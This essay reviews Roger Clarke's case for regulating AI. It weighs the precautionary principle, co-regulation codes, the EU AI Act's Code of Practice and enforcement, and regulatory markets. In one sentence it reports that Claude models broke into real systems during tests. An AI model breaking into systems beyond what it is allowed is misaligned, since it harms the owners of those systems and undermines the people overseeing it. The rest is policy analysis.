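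The weaker form is more demanding than its name suggests. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein also distinguishes weak versions from strong ones, but his weak versions hold only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He thinks no reasonable person could object to that, and he associates shifting the burden of proof with the strong versions.

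Clarke also has an argument for readers who doubt that AI's threats are substantial. He argues that AI's promoters predict an enormous impact, and that such a large impact is enough to trigger at least the weaker form.

The court case he cites for the strong form weakens this argument. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, wanted to build a mobile phone base station, and the local council refused because residents feared the radiation. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2006), the court found that the emissions met the safety standard and that the fears had no rational foundation. It held that the precautionary principle did not apply, and let Telstra build. Estcourt (2014), in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, explains the test that Australian courts took from the case. The principle applies only if there is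 a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, which can be remote but not far-fetched, and scientific uncertainty about that threat. The developer then has to show that the threat is absent or negligible, and any precaution must be proportionate.

A large impact does not meet this test by itself. A forecast that AI will transform medicine predicts a benefit, and somebody still has to describe a credible way for the change to do serious damage. Clarke writes in his 2020 article that technology with big benefits necessarily harms at least some people. But harm to some people, which a new railway also causes, falls well short of serious or irreversible damage.

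The fallback also depends on forecasts that Clarke does not believe. It has some force against a promoter who promises to transform the world and denies that anyone needs to check the consequences, but it gives no reason to act to a legislator who shares Clarke's scepticism. By 2026, however, his case for precaution no longer needs this fallback, because there are grounds to suspect harm whatever the size of AI's other effects. Sunstein (2024) notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that some people think AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and Claude models have already broken into real systems during tests.

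Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. If a regulator holds back a diagnostic system until its developer proves it safe, patients avoid the system's errors but still face the errors doctors make without it. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains and concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes.

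In Sunstein's account, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. Suppose one option leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and another to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner would avoid the worst case when the threat is credible, nobody can assign probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable.

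Much of AI fails the condition about gains, since people would care a great deal about losing a better diagnosis. But whether the condition is met depends on the precaution. A ban on medical AI would mean giving up a lot, while a few weeks of outside testing for a model that might help someone attack a power grid would usually mean giving up very little. So Gardiner's reply justifies some precautions against catastrophe, but not a general rule that developers must prove AI safe before anyone uses it.

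Australian courts avoid paralysis by comparing the risks of the available options rather than trying to remove every risk. They may let a project expand in steps as people learn more about its effects. Kaivanto (2025) describes a similar middle course for AI, a "wait-and-monitor" range in which regulators and companies use sandboxes, or supervised trials, to learn about the expected costs and adapt the rules or the product. This kind of precaution is workable, but its requirements vary by case, so it does not support Clarke's general conclusion that regulation must come before deployment.

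Clarke's argument also contains a tension over the burden of proof. He endorses a principle from the Australian Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that governments should not regulate until they have clearly shown a need for action and explained why existing measures are insufficient. This puts the burden on the regulator, whereas precaution puts it on the developer. Clarke relies on both within a few paragraphs, then writes that there is a strong case for intervention unless someone can show that appropriate measures are already in place.

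The two burdens are compatible if they apply to different questions. A government should have to show that a type of system poses a credible threat and that existing measures do not deal with it. After that, it is fair to make the developer of a particular system show that the system is safe enough, because the developer knows most about it. But then the case for setting up the regime must rest on the evidence about harm, markets, existing law and self-regulation, not on precaution.

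### What the world wants

The title of the first article makes a claim about public opinion, but Clarke cites no survey to support it. He mentions warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and he predicts that aggrieved victims will strike back against the technology. In 2020 he suggested that the 50 principles had "at least superficial validity" as a proxy for what the public thinks. However, companies, governments and campaigners wrote the source documents, and the public never endorsed the combined list of what they asked for. The proxy would also fit Clarke's own argument poorly, because only two of the 30 documents mention the precautionary principle.

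Better evidence came in 2025, when Nicole Gillespie and colleagues published *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. So Clarke's title was broadly right by 2025, though the survey cannot show what people wanted in 2019. The survey is also weak support for any particular law, because someone who wants a ban on faked videos and someone who wants to appeal against a refused loan can both say that AI needs regulation.

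## Co-regulation: the scheme Clarke proposes and the evidence on it

Rules for AI could come from companies, parliaments or something in between. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, Clarke arranges the options in layers, from limits that nobody designed up to statute, and judges how well each would suit AI.

| Layer | Form | Clarke's view of it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural controls | Useful but insufficient |
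| 2 | Infrastructural regulation: limits built into the technology | Most promising in medical devices |
| 3 | Self-regulation by an organisation | Very unlikely to protect people |
| 4 | Self-regulation by an industry | Very unlikely to protect people |
| 5a | Meta-regulation: the law requires organisations to have rules but leaves the content to them | Unsuitable |
| 5b | Co-regulation: a negotiated code with a statute behind it | The best main instrument |
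| 6 | Formal regulation: a statute sets the requirements directly | Suitable for a few clear bans |

Clarke expects a working regime to combine several of these forms, so his question is which one should do most of the work.

The steam-engine governor is an early example of infrastructural regulation, because it limits the engine's speed without anybody enforcing a rule. Clarke thinks such controls work worst where values conflict, circumstances vary or technology changes quickly, and these conditions apply to much of AI. No component can settle how a lender should weigh the risk of default against an applicant's need for a loan. He also points out that even moderately expensive drones lack collision detection and a backup communication channel. But that shows only that manufacturers don't add these features voluntarily, and a law could require them.

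Clarke's example of meta-regulation is an exemption in Australia's privacy law for media organisations that publicly commit to published privacy standards. The law sets no minimum for the standards, and he calls the results "vacuous and unenforced".

Statute, by contrast, has real force but is hard to get right. Clarke complains that it is subject to lobbying behind the scenes and adapts slowly. He sees "minimal chances of coherent discussions about AI taking place in parliaments", and expects laws that are both onerous and ineffective. He makes an exception for simple prohibitions and names one, a ban on fully autonomous passenger flights. This ban would not have covered the Boeing 737 MAX, which had pilots on board and a single dangerous automatic feature.

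### The five elements

Clarke wants a statute that provides for the following:

1. A minister or an independent commission can approve codes, which must embody principles listed in the statute. Negotiated codes have priority, but the minister or commission can impose one if negotiation fails.
2. One or more institutions negotiate the codes and keep them up to date. All the affected parties take part and agree, especially the people the rules should protect.
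3. These institutions have the resources they need.
4. One or more regulators can investigate complaints, open investigations of their own, impose penalties and prosecute.
5. The regulators have a duty to use those powers.

Clarke suggests his 50 principles as a template for what codes must contain. In lending, for example, the statute might require lenders to give refused applicants an explanation they can understand. Lenders, software vendors and consumer groups would then negotiate what the explanation has to include and how lenders should test their software. Once the minister approved the code, a regulator could punish a lender that broke it.

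The scheme depends on the power to impose a code. If everybody has to agree, a lender that likes things as they are can refuse. With the reserve power in place, the lender has to compare the draft with whatever the minister would impose. The threat works only if the lender expects the imposed code to be stricter and to arrive soon, and Clarke sets no deadline. Consumer groups can also hold out if they expect the minister to side with them. In practice, then, the code the parties agree on depends on what they expect the minister to impose.

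The duty to enforce is aimed at regulators that do not use the powers they have. Clarke does not explain who could hold a regulator to this duty. A regulator with few staff also has to choose its cases. A duty to investigate serious complaints, and to publish reasons for dropping them, would be easier to apply.

Clarke would start with robots, particularly those that move around in public places, and with machine-learning techniques such as neural networks. He thinks a scheme for medical implants would be easy to develop and could later extend to other enhancements of the body. He prefers separate regulatory streams for different technologies, with duties for each stage of the supply chain, because "AI" is too diffuse a target. By 2026 he had gone further, suggesting in his evaluation of the EU's AI Act that the focus shift away from AI, and citing a proposal to regulate all automated decision-making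 systems. That proposal would cover Robodebt whether or not it counted as AI.

### The record of co-regulation

Clarke himself supplies the strongest evidence against his proposal. He admits that effective co-regulation is "not easy to find". In Australia, one regulator administers codes for broadcasting and telecommunications, and another does so for banking. Clarke thinks these arrangements help business and offer "a veneer of regulation", but fail to control behaviour that the public finds unacceptable. He blames such failures on the people who draft codes, who tend to exclude or stifle weaker parties, and on regulators, who often don't or can't enforce the terms.

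Clarke offers no cases or figures to support his verdict on the Australian codes, so it is hard to tell how badly they failed or whether statute alone would have done better. But he has little reason to exaggerate the failures of co-regulation, since he favours it.

Clarke replies that co-regulation can still work, "provided that all of the key characteristics are designed into the scheme". This claim is difficult to test, because whenever a scheme fails, its defenders can point to a missing characteristic. Some of his conditions are also beyond a designer's control and cannot be written into a statute. He says the scheme needs a trigger, such as a zealous and persuasive minister, and governments that stay committed and do not give in to vested interests.

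He also treats meta-regulation more harshly than co-regulation. He rejects it partly because good examples are very hard to find, yet he allows that it could work if the law imposed comprehensive requirements. Good examples of co-regulation are just as scarce, and he likewise says it could work under certain conditions. The main difference is that co-regulation gives the affected public a part in writing the rules, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the public would have any influence over them.

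### Capture of the negotiations

The companies that lobby parliaments would also send people to negotiate codes. These negotiations would probably be more technical than a parliamentary debate and get less press coverage. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, note that large companies can support full-time staff to work on technical standards much more easily than small businesses and public-interest groups can. (Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark at Anthropic.)

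Clarke's scheme partly protects against this, since the affected public must agree to a code and the minister can step in. The funding in his third element could also pay for advocates, although he assigns it only to the negotiating institutions and their processes. He doesn't say who would speak for refused loan applicants, who mostly don't know each other and have no association. A legislator who adopted the scheme should fund these applicants' representatives directly and have somebody other than the industry choose them.

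Capture could also happen before any negotiation starts, because a parliament has to pass the statute. If parliaments cannot discuss AI coherently, Clarke's own scheme is at risk. He could reply that parliament would only need to debate general principles, which are easier to discuss than the technical detail left to a code. But penalties and the reserve power belong in the statute, and lobbyists would probably fight hard over them. Moving the detail into a code therefore does more to address parliament's ignorance than to limit lobbying.

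### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is similar enough to Clarke's design to compare with it. The AI Act sets out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code explains how to meet them on transparency, copyright and safety.

Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the drafting had nearly 1,000 participants. Under Article 56 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), officials should aim for codes that take "due account" of everyone's interests, "including affected persons". This is weaker than Clarke's requirement, because officials can take account of people's interests without getting their agreement. The number of participants is also a poor guide to who had influence. Clarke thinks power in the Act's code processes is heavily weighted towards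 providers and the organisations that use AI. An industry association quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) complained that the final text still put a disproportionate burden on providers. Both could be right, since providers could have had the most influence and still not got everything they wanted.

The Code also has weaker legal force. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes it as non-binding guidance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way. The Commission may also approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, an option listed in the Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*.

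The reserve power is the closest match. The text of Article 56, as given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allowed the Commission to set common rules if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, found the code inadequate. Clarke's version has no such date. The drafters missed their original deadline of 2 May but finished about three weeks before 2 August. The threat of common rules may have helped, but the providers' duties also began on 2 August, which was another reason to finish.

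Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents.

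The EU appears to have few resources for this job. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the enforcement team at 38 people, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

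Clarke would also want a duty to enforce. The Commission has begun to use its powers without being forced to, but its willingness to enforce will face a harder test when a large company gives an unsatisfactory answer. The European experience so far shows that a code backed by serious fines and a reserve power tied to a set date is politically possible. It is much weaker evidence that affected people can really influence the text.

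### Clarke's scores for the AI Act

Clarke has a much lower opinion of the Act as a whole. He scored it out of 100 against 16 criteria. Six concern process and are worth up to 5 points each, and ten concern the regime's content and outcomes and are worth up to 7 each. The scores appear in an annex, *Application of the Regulatory Design and Evaluation Framework* (Clarke, 2026).

| Part of the Act | Score out of 100 |
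|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 37 |
| High-risk uses | 30 |
| Limited-risk uses, with duties of transparency only | 24 |
| General-purpose models | Not scored |

Clarke did not score the rules for general-purpose models because he thought them too slight to count as a regulatory regime.

Clarke's main complaint is that the Act is easy to avoid. He counts more than 20 exclusions from its eight prohibitions. The high-risk category includes decisions about credit and welfare benefits, but providers can often decide whether their own system belongs in it. He also objects that a person harmed by a high-risk system has no right to the reasoning behind a decision. Article 86 gives them an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", which Clarke considers empty. A court might read those words more generously and require a lender to name the factors that counted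 most against an applicant.

The scores deserve little weight. Clarke chose the criteria, the weights and the marks, and he acknowledges that an objective score is impossible. He tested the Act on 12 applications of AI, 8 of which fell completely outside it, but he had devised them to illustrate loopholes. The high-risk score of 30 also seems not to add up. Clarke describes the process mark as a bare pass and puts the other marks below 15%. If a bare pass means half of the 30 process points, the total is at most about 25.

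Clarke also assessed the rules' outcomes too early, when most of the rules did not yet apply. Amendments in 2026 then delayed some of them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement, gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Clarke's May 2026 draft reported no regulatory action by the AI Office, but the August requests have since made that out of date.

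His list of exceptions is more useful than his marks because anyone can check it against the text. The delay also supports his complaint about lobbying. A person refused credit by a high-risk system in 2026 gets no benefit from the duties the Act imposes on such systems.

### Clarke's position in 2026

Clarke still favours co-regulation. In *Regulatory Regimes for Disruptive IT* (Clarke, 2026), published in the April 2026 issue of the same journal, he keeps the five elements in a refined form and defends them with a case from finance. Before the global financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority regulated banks through broad principles. Clarke argues that this approach failed because nobody turned the principles into specific rules and enforced them, a job he assigns to codes.

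He also distinguishes more sharply between real co-regulation and imitations. His hierarchy now has seven layers, and he places "pseudo" co-regulation among the forms of self-regulation. To count as real co-regulation, a code must be enforceable, and advocates for the people it protects must have strong influence over its wording. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves even fewer examples by which to judge co-regulation, because the failed codes no longer count. Clarke first proposed co-regulation for internet privacy in 1999, and he concedes that there has been little progress since then in bringing digital companies under control.

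In 2019 Clarke wanted regulation before deployment, but he now accepts that light measures may be appropriate at first, with stricter control as a technology matures. This is close to the approach he criticises in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, although he admits that the immaturity of generative AI might justify it there.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first published a rival design in 2019, the year of Clarke's series. Under their design, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on the rate at which banks approve fraudulent transactions. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes, and requires companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators compete to find better methods, and the government audits their results.

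Hadfield and Clark want to fix two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a word like "fair" into a test that software can pass or fail, and industry standards bodies, which have the knowledge, are not accountable to voters. The second problem challenges Clarke's scheme, because Hadfield and Clark don't think opening standards bodies to more people would solve it. A system cannot satisfy every statistical measure of fairness, so somebody has to choose among them. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make such choices, while Clarke would leave many of them to negotiators. He would have to answer that the statute's principles limit the negotiators and that a public authority approves the result.

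An obvious weakness of their own design is that each company picks and pays its regulator. A private regulator that wants clients has a reason to be lenient, and only the government's audits would deter it. Audits can work for fraudulent transactions, which are frequent enough to count, but they would reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators would have the same clean record.

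The two designs could be combined. Negotiators who include the affected public could decide what a lender owes a refused applicant, and licensed testers could compete to find the best way to check that the lender's software complies. Both arrangements would still need a public regulator with the resources to supervise whoever checks compliance.
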